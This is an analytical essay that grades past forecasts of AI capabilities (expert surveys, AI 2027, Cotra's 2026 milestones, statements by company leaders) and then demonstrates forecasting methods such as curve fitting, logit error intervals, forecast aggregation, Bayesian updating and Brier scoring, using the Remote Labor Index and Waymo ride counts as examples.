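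The group median beat most individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but a median can't remove an error that everyone shares. When a single model raises scores on several tests, forecasters who expected too little progress get all of those questions wrong together. The same forecasters will look skilled if progress stalls for a year. Organisers can separate skill from a lucky bias towards fast or slow progress only by asking questions that resolve in different years and don't all depend on the same few models. LEAP frequently asks the same people questions with deadlines in 2026, 2027 and 2030, so it should eventually make that comparison possible.

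## How dated predictions about tasks turned out

A test score can be easy to predict and still reveal little about whether a system can do a particular job. Some forecasters have instead predicted that AI would do a specific task by a given date, such as folding laundry by 2022. Such predictions now come from ten years of surveys of AI researchers, the scenario AI 2027, Cotra's forecasts for 2026 and the public claims of AI company leaders.

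### Eight tasks from the researchers' list

In 2023 AI Impacts asked each respondent about four of its 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Almost all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are comparable. The table shows when the researchers' combined forecast for each task reached 50 per cent. "By 2033" means that the 2023 respondents gave the task at least a 50 per cent chance within ten years.

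| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a professional tester at all Atari games | 2025 | By 2033 | Early. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human scores on a standard set of 57 games in 2020. |
| Play StarCraft at the top level from video of the screen | 2022 | By 2033 | Disputed. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 per cent of players in 2019, but it received data from the game instead of video. |
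| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | By 2033 | Early. GPT-4 could do it by 2023. |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | By 2033 | Apparently still open. |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2060 | 2045 | Early, probably in 2026. |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 | Claimed in September 2026, but unconfirmed. |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | By 2033 | Late. Robots fold clothes in company videos, but no public test seems to have shown one matching a shop worker. |
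| Wire a new house | Not asked | 2040 | Open, and not yet due. |

For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 dates were only one year earlier on average. From the 2024 round, Todd gives a date of about 2054 for the famous open problem, four years later than the 2023 date, although researchers had meanwhile brought forward their date for machines doing every task. Todd's figure is a median and the 2023 date comes from averaged curves, so the two may not be comparable.

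Predictions were furthest off in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers accepted. Relying on OpenAI's claims, Todd counts hundreds more by October. He also thinks AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians have not validated that proof and may need several years to do so.

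The researchers also got the order of tasks wrong. They expected a bestselling novel about 20 years before publishable theorems. At the time, language models wrote fluently but did badly at competition mathematics, and the researchers in effect assumed that this weakness would last.

Forecasts of when AI will write a bestselling novel are unstable, too. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported a 2019 survey of researchers that gave a 50 per cent chance by 2034. They also recalculated the date from the 2016 survey, combining the same answers by a different method, and got 2059, ten years later than the published date. A bestseller is also an odd test of writing, since sales depend on marketing and the author's name.

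Grace and colleagues compared researchers' predicted dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016. By 2022 and 2023, the dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. Some of this shift may be an artefact of the question. Someone who answers "in eight years" in both 2016 and 2022 has moved the date six years later without becoming more pessimistic. AI Impacts also kept old tasks on the list whether or not a system had already done them.

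Only 7.6 per cent of the respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The 2024 round probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, as Portfolio notes, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its sample from.

### What "feasible" allows

"Feasible" meant that a leading lab could build the system within a year, so a task was feasible up to a year before a working system appeared. If GPT-4 could write the history essay in March 2023, the task was feasible by about March 2022, and the 2016 forecast of 2026 was four years too late instead of three. Measuring from the date a system appeared therefore makes forecasts that were too slow look a little better than they were.

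The definition also leaves room to dispute whether the predicted date for folding laundry was missed. Several well-funded robotics companies have tried for years to automate the task, which is decent evidence that it wasn't feasible in 2022. But the largest AI labs spent most of their money on language models, so a defender of the 2022 date could argue that the task was feasible with more investment.

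The wording of individual tasks causes further disputes. The essay had to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 looked for copied passages. Many schools now use software that looks for AI writing, so a strict judge could say AI still hasn't done the task. Loose judgements are just as common. In the comments on *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, one reader thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 can "probably" write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, though an expert would need days to check that properly.

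### AI 2027's pace

The scenario AI 2027 follows a fictional AI company from mid-2025 until AI systems take over its research in 2027. In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded the part about 2025 by estimating how fast progress on each measurable prediction had been compared with the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 0.65 times as fast. At that pace, a step that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18.

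This number depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so the project averaged within categories first and got 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging all 15 directly gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84.

OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario and METR's time horizons kept up with its underlying model, but other items were well behind:

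- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. A leading company was supposed to reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October, after six months instead of two.
- The speed-up of AI research by AI was about as large at the end of 2025 as the scenario had assumed for its beginning, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of the starting point.

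The project found most of the descriptive predictions on pace. The scenario had computer-using assistants struggling to find users in mid-2025 while specialised coding agents changed programmers' work. As predicted, few people used ChatGPT's agent, while Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $500 million by September. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine. Some of the grading is generous. The scenario had agents taking instructions through office chat programs, and the project accepts "the spirit of the prediction" although it doubts that much of this happened. It also acknowledges that one correct passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true at publication.

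Progress caught up in 2026 to 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, according to a later estimate by the project that Todd cites. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The research speed-up has also nearly caught up with the scenario, which put it at 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The project's November estimate, based on METR's work at Anthropic, was 1.7 times. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the second comes from a single company.

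Todd adds that AI 2027 described its authors' most likely path. Their median dates were later, so they should have expected a pace somewhat below 1.

### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

In mid-January 2026 Cotra made two predictions in each of five areas. She gave the easier one about an 80 per cent chance of happening by the end of the year and the harder one about 20 per cent. The table shows their status on 13 August, according to her own review.

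| Area | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party for 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | A ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
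| Making games | A two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | A ten-hour adventure as good as the admired ones | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Disputed |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 needed months to finish Pokémon Red in May, but Fable finished a remake of it in about 50 hours in June. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the Olympiad in July.

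Cotra at first thought that AI had also done the mathematics paper. When she posted this, several people replied that AI agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. She now calls the prediction ambiguous but beaten in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. Read strictly, the prediction is still open, since she wrote "write a paper" and not "prove a theorem".

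She estimates that, overall, AI is reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she predicted. The count of finished tasks is weaker evidence for this than it seems. She reviewed the list seven months into a period of eleven and a half. If the chance of success accumulates evenly, an 80 per cent forecast for the year implies

1 − 0.2^(7/11.5) ≈ 62 per cent

by the review, and a 20 per cent forecast implies about 13 per cent. For five tasks of each kind, that makes just under four successes. She found three fairly clear ones, plus the disputed paper and the unclear birthday party, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster would expect. Better models arrive later in the year, so the expected number by August may have been lower. Her impression of faster progress seems to rest mainly on mathematics, which ran far ahead. She judges organising and video to be roughly on track.

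Two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, did much of the checking. Fable at first counted the four-minute film as done, but the best examples the models could find were simpler scenes, such as swimming fish.

### What company leaders said about coding and office work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, and nobody counts all the code being written. For software as a whole, the claim was almost certainly wrong in September 2025. Even if it came true, customers might see little effect, because AI tools have increased the number of lines of code far more than the number of software releases.

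In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers adopted agents quickly in 2025, as Claude Code's revenue shows. Agents for general office work had few users, and there is little sign that they changed most companies' output.

Amodei also warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That period ends in 2030, and because he said only that AI "could" do this, the claim won't be strictly false even if the jobs remain. So far AI has had no large effect on employment.

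### Todd's case that nearly everyone was too slow

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, company leaders slightly overestimated the pace of AI progress, while nearly everyone else underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it by more than AI researchers did.

Todd's best example is mathematics. In December 2024 the researchers' median forecast was that AI would take about 29 years to solve a famous open problem. If the September 2026 proof holds, AI did it in less than two, and the forecast was about 16 times too long. Todd had given this kind of result a 7 per cent chance by December 2027, because he thought problems that need a new idea were very different from ones with known answers. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the advance in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". LEAP's experts were closer than the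 researchers. Murphy and colleagues report that their median probability was 60 per cent that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

The leaders' errors are larger than "only a little" suggests, though. Todd's rule of reading "six months" as six to 18 allows events to take up to three times as long as a leader said. Amodei's twelve months for essentially all code would become anything up to March 2028. Time horizons that double every 89 days grow 17-fold in a year, so the rule leaves a near-term forecaster with a very wide range. An error of up to a factor of three is still better than one of a factor of 16, but a leader's date is more useful as an early bound than as a median.

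Todd also chose which quantities to compare. Of his own five forecasts for LEAP, the two that missed were both of test scores. The outcomes for METR's time horizon, AI-assisted work and revenue all fell within his ranges. Scoring only economic quantities would therefore show less underestimation, except on revenue. Forecasters did not all underestimate progress on tests, either. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Digest survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks.

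His ranking of groups may not last either, because by spring 2026 the superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had become more optimistic than the experts about long software tasks.

Most forecasters rightly expected small effects on GDP and employment, and anyone who read the leaders as predicting rapid disruption expected change too soon. Similarly, in *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*, a forecaster reviewing his own record found that capabilities had improved quickly but that effects on the world, especially protests and public backlash, had come more slowly than he expected. Todd's argument is therefore convincing for capability and AI companies' revenue, but much weaker for everything that depends on other people changing how they work.

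### Which kinds of task came early

AI has mostly become able to do digital tasks that are easy to check sooner than forecasters expected, and physical or safety-critical work later. Easy checking helps because a system can attempt thousands of proofs overnight and a program can mark each one, which also gives developers a reward signal for training. A robot that folds shirts has to practise with real cloth or in an imperfect simulation, and resetting after each failure takes time.

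The researchers' revisions fit this pattern. In 2022 and 2023 they expected surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants to be automated later than they had predicted in 2016, but AI researchers earlier. Driverless taxis also fit, reaching customers years after the dates their makers had predicted.

High-school essays are an exception, because a teacher has to judge each one, yet AI could write them about four years earlier than predicted. Plentiful examples probably mattered more than easy checking, since the internet is full of essays and nobody has comparable records of how hands move while folding a shirt. SWE-bench Verified is an exception in the other direction, because programs mark it automatically, yet scores rose more slowly in 2025 than AI 2027 or the AI Digest respondents predicted. That delay lasted months, while the one for laundry has lasted more than four years.

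The birthday party is harder to explain. Planning one is mostly digital, the stakes are low, and success is easy to check. Cotra thinks every component seems to be within AI's reach, yet she found no documented example of AI organizing one. Perhaps setting up an agent isn't worth the effort for a party, or perhaps agents still fail at jobs that last for weeks and involve other people. If the second explanation is right, AI will take longer than predicted to do many office jobs, even though they involve no physical work.

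The evidence about safety-critical work mixes forecasts about adoption with forecasts about feasibility. Hinton's error about radiologists was largely about adoption, because software could read some scans well long before hospitals let it work alone. The surveys asked about feasibility. Laundry is the only physical task among the eight in the first table that clearly missed its date, and house wiring isn't due until 2040. The claim that physical capabilities arrive later than forecast therefore rests on few examples, and it could weaken quickly if robots improve.

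Cotra also notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI systems. The same is probably true of the researchers' list. Clients' requests are often vaguer than "win this game" or "prove this theorem", so forecasts for ordinary paid work should have later dates than forecasts for the tasks on these lists.

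## Combining the evidence into one forecast

Suppose a forecaster in mid-November 2026 wants to estimate the probability that the best published score on the Remote Labor Index will reach 50 per cent by 1 July 2027. The record is 41.3 per cent, or 99 of the 240 projects, so a system would have to succeed on at least 120.

She first sets the rules for resolving the question. The score must be a human-judged automation rate on the Center for AI Safety or Scale Labs leaderboard and must cover all 240 projects. Coverage matters because Fable 5's first published score, in July, covered only 218. A system that passed 110 of 218 would score 50.5 per cent, but only 45.8 per cent if it failed the other 22. If nobody publishes a new score, the question resolves no, and if both leaderboards disappear, it is void.

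### Three curves and their weights

A straight line fitted to the index's records of October 2025 and July 2026 gave 36 per cent for July 2027, a logistic curve gave 79 and an exponential curve gave 251. The record has already passed 36 per cent, so she refits all three using the November score. The line now gives 67 per cent, the logistic gives 86, and the exponential passes 100 within four months. All three are above 50, so her answer depends on how far progress could fall short of the curves.

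Part of the past rise came from the better testing conditions of July 2026. Nobody has measured how much, so she assumes that a quarter of past growth was a one-time gain. The line then rises by 2.4 points a month instead of 3.2 and reaches 61 per cent in July, while the logistic curve reaches 79 per cent.

She doesn't add anything for bigger budgets. The Center for AI Safety sets its spending limit so that not too many projects reach it, which suggests more money alone would help only a little. For the same reason, Anthropic's lower price for Fable 5.2 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens) probably won't raise scores much.

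Next she weights each curve by judgement. The logistic suits percentages and came closer than the line in November, but the whole forecast depends heavily on one product, Fable 5.2. In late October the best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard was 21.25 per cent, and curves fitted without Fable 5.2 would give only 34 per cent (line) and 56 per cent (logistic) for July 2027. The projects that no system has passed are probably also harder than the rest. She therefore gives the line slightly more weight than the logistic.

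The exponential trend gets a weight of 5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes the index's trend as exponential and notes that ByteDance found a similar pace on EdgeBench, a test of how quickly agents learn after deployment. Learning speed on EdgeBench doubles every three months, and it can keep doubling for much longer than the index can, because the index is a percentage.

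### Setting an interval from past errors

To turn a projected score into a probability, she needs to know how wrong such projections usually are. She uses eight earlier forecasts of percentage scores made about a year ahead (four from Steinhardt's first contest and four from the AI Digest survey). For each, she converts the forecast and the result to odds, p/(1 − p), and divides the larger by the smaller, because equal ratios of odds are equal steps on the logit scale. The largest miss was on MATH, where the forecast was 12.7 per cent (odds of 0.15) and the result was 50.3 per cent (odds of 1.01), a factor of seven. The other factors were 2.8, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.03.

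The root mean square of the logarithms of these factors is 0.84. Her forecast covers eight months from the November record instead of twelve. If errors build up like a series of independent surprises, they grow with the square root of time:

s = 0.84 × √(8/12) ≈ 0.69.

Since e^0.69 is about 2, her typical miss should be a factor of two in the odds. If L is the logit of a curve's projected score and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of reaching 50 per cent is

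P = Φ(L/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the line, L is 0.43 and the chance is 74 per cent.

| Curve | Projection for July 2027, after the deduction | Chance of at least 50% | Weight (assumption) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 61% | 74% | 50% | 37 points |
| Logistic | 79% | 97% | 45% | 44 points |
| Exponential | Over 100% | 99% | 5% | 5 points |

The total is about 85 per cent, assuming somebody tests a new leading system and publishes the result in time. The Center for AI Safety says it will keep adding major models, but human review is slow, and a company could hold back its next model. The forecaster also assumes a 5 per cent chance of no new result, which lowers the forecast to 0.95 × 85, or about 81 per cent.

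The forecast is 70 per cent if all the weight goes on the line and 92 per cent if it all goes on the logistic. With the original weights, it is 70 per cent if half of past growth was a one-time gain and 88 per cent if none was. Testing one older model under both the July and launch conditions would therefore be as useful to her as a better theory of growth curves.

The same calculation gives a median of about 70 per cent for the record itself, with an 80 per cent interval from 41 to 89. The lower end is the present record, because she puts the chance that no system beats it by July at about 11 per cent. The past errors don't justify a narrower interval, such as 65 to 75 per cent, even though it would look more expert.

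Quantities without a ceiling, such as revenue, don't need the conversion to odds. The AI Digest survey's one-year revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. A forecaster who now predicts revenue of $100 billion in a year's time should give an interval at least as wide as about $50 billion to $200 billion, unless she can explain why her method is better.

### Adding other people's probabilities

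Suppose five colleagues give 55, 70, 79, 85 and 98 per cent for the same question. Three common ways to combine their forecasts are to take the mean of the probabilities, take the median, or average the log odds (logits) and convert the result back to a probability. The table shows the result of each method, and how it changes if the most confident colleague says 99.9 per cent instead of 98.

| Method | With 98% | With 99.9% |
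|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77% | 78% |
| Median | 79% | 79% |
| Average of log odds | 83% | 90% |

Averaging log odds rightly treats the step from 98 to 99.9 per cent as large, since the chance of failure falls from one in 50 to one in 1,000. This helps if the forecaster who gives the higher figure has good reason to be sure, but it is a serious weakness if he is careless. A single answer of 100 per cent would push the group's forecast to 100 per cent.

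Clemen (1989), in *Combining Forecasts*, a review of the research, concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy substantially and that simple methods often do about as well as complicated ones. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, tested a method that averages the log odds of the forecasts and then multiplies the average by a number that can push the result further from 50 per cent. It beat several widely used alternatives on over 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events.

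Pushing a combined forecast towards 0 or 100 makes sense when people know different things. Suppose two people begin at even odds and each learns a separate fact that doubles the odds. Each says 67 per cent, but someone who knew both facts would have odds of four to one and say 80. If both had learned the same fact, 67 would be right. The forecaster's colleagues have all seen the same leaderboard and read much the same news, so she uses the median of the forecasts without adjusting it. She chose the median because it limits the effect of one careless answer. With her own 81 per cent as the sixth opinion, her final forecast is 80 per cent.

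### Updating when news arrives

Her first news comes within days. On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this news if the record will reach 50 per cent, divided by the probability of seeing it if the record won't. Companies announce higher scores at almost every launch, whatever happens later on the index, so the ratio must be close to 1. If a forecaster assumes a ratio of 1.1, her odds go from 4 to 4.4 and her forecast from 80 to 81 per cent.

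Even that may be generous. OpenAI's comparison used 122 tasks for Astra and 113 for Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK also reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which had passed 20.8 per cent of the index's projects. A similar gain on the index would put the new Astra near 26 per cent, well short of the record, but the two tests are too different for this to be more than a rough check.

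A new score on the index itself is a reason to recalculate the whole forecast. Suppose it is 1 March 2027 and the record has risen to 47 per cent. She refits the curves, keeps the same weights and deduction, and reduces the typical error to 0.84 × √(4/12), or 0.48, because four months remain. She also raises the chance of no further result in time to 10 per cent. Her forecast falls from 81 per cent in November to 70 per cent. The new record lowers it because her adjusted curves had put the score at 51 to 62 per cent by March.

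If new systems had been tested by March without beating 41.3 per cent, the same steps would give a forecast of 54 per cent. If no new systems had been tested, she should lower her forecast by less, because a lack of tests is weaker evidence about AI than a failed attempt. A score of 50 per cent or more would settle the question immediately.

### Scoring the forecast

If the record reaches 50 per cent, her forecast of 80 per cent gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, she scores 0.64, whether the best system stopped at 49 per cent or nobody published a result. A colleague who said 95 per cent would score 0.0025 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

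Some forecasting sites average the score over the life of the question. Suppose she holds 80 per cent for the 106 days to 1 March and 70 per cent for the remaining 122. She scores

(106 × 0.04 + 122 × 0.09)/228 ≈ 0.07

if the answer is yes, and 0.56 if it is no. The update in March would cost her a little in the first case and save her more in the second.

### An adoption question

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these benchmarks to go with real usefulness, but they warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that whole professions can be automated. A record score of 50 per cent therefore wouldn't mean that clients had moved half of their freelance work to AI.

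Market data show how loose the connection can be. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Siddiq and Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7 per cent. At the end of that period, the record on the index was 4.2 per cent. The record has since risen tenfold, but demand can't have fallen by 70 per cent as a result. Siddiq and Zhang also found that a freelancer's price had become a better predictor of who got hired, while profiles, education and client ratings had become worse ones, a change that a test of quality would miss completely.

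A forecast of adoption should therefore start from the growth in use. For example, a forecaster might ask whether Waymo will announce a million paid rides in one week by 1 July 2027. Waymo probably sold between 500,000 and 630,000 rides a week in September 2026, so she starts from the midpoint, 565,000. She assumes a typical error of a factor of 1.5, which roughly matches the interval already given for the end of 2027.

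| Growth from September 2026 | Rides a week, 1 July 2027 | Chance of a million | Weight (assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent a year, as in California | 780,000 | 27% | 45% |
| Doubling every 11 months | 1.03 million | 53% | 45% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.45 million | 82% | 10% |

The weighted chance is 44 per cent before accounting for California's ban on freeway driving. The earlier pause coincided with a 13 per cent fall in Californian rides, which make up a little over 60 per cent of Waymo's total. A ban that lasts until July might therefore remove 8 per cent of all rides, which would cut the chance to 37 per cent. If the ban is equally likely to last or to end early, the average is 40 per cent. Waymo might also reach a million without announcing it, so the forecaster multiplies by 0.85, also an assumption, and gets 34 per cent.

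The forecast depends most on the growth rate. It would be 20 per cent with all the weight on California's pace and 41 per cent with all the weight on the 11-month doubling. Knowing for certain whether the freeway ban will last would put it at 31 or 37 per cent. Better test results would change the forecast only if they persuaded a regulator to lift the ban or more people to ride.

### Checking someone else's forecast

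The same steps help in judging a published prediction. For example, when the record reached 41.3 per cent, the Center for AI Safety wrote that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, according to Welingelichte Kringen.

1. What is the target? The prediction covers all remote work and includes cost. The index leaves out much remote work, and its main score ignores cost.

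2. What date does the baseline have? Here the score was new, which a reader could check in a few minutes.

3. Which curve connects the present to the future? The Center cites a doubling every three months, which can't last. A reader should ask for a forecast from a curve that respects the ceiling.

4. Is there an interval, and is it at least as wide as past errors? "May soon" has neither a date nor a probability, so nobody could ever score it.

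5. What is the forecaster's record? The reader should look for earlier predictions with dates and probabilities, including the failures. Running a good test of AI systems is a different skill from predicting its results.

6. Who gains if people believe it? The Center for AI Safety campaigns about the dangers of AI, so rapid progress supports its case. Companies have interests too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reports larger budgets for AI-related freelance projects, and both firms earn more when clients buy such projects. An interest is a reason to check the figures, not to discard them. Human reviewers compared the 240 deliverables with the freelancers' work, so the score of 41.3 per cent deserves much more trust than the prediction that came with it.
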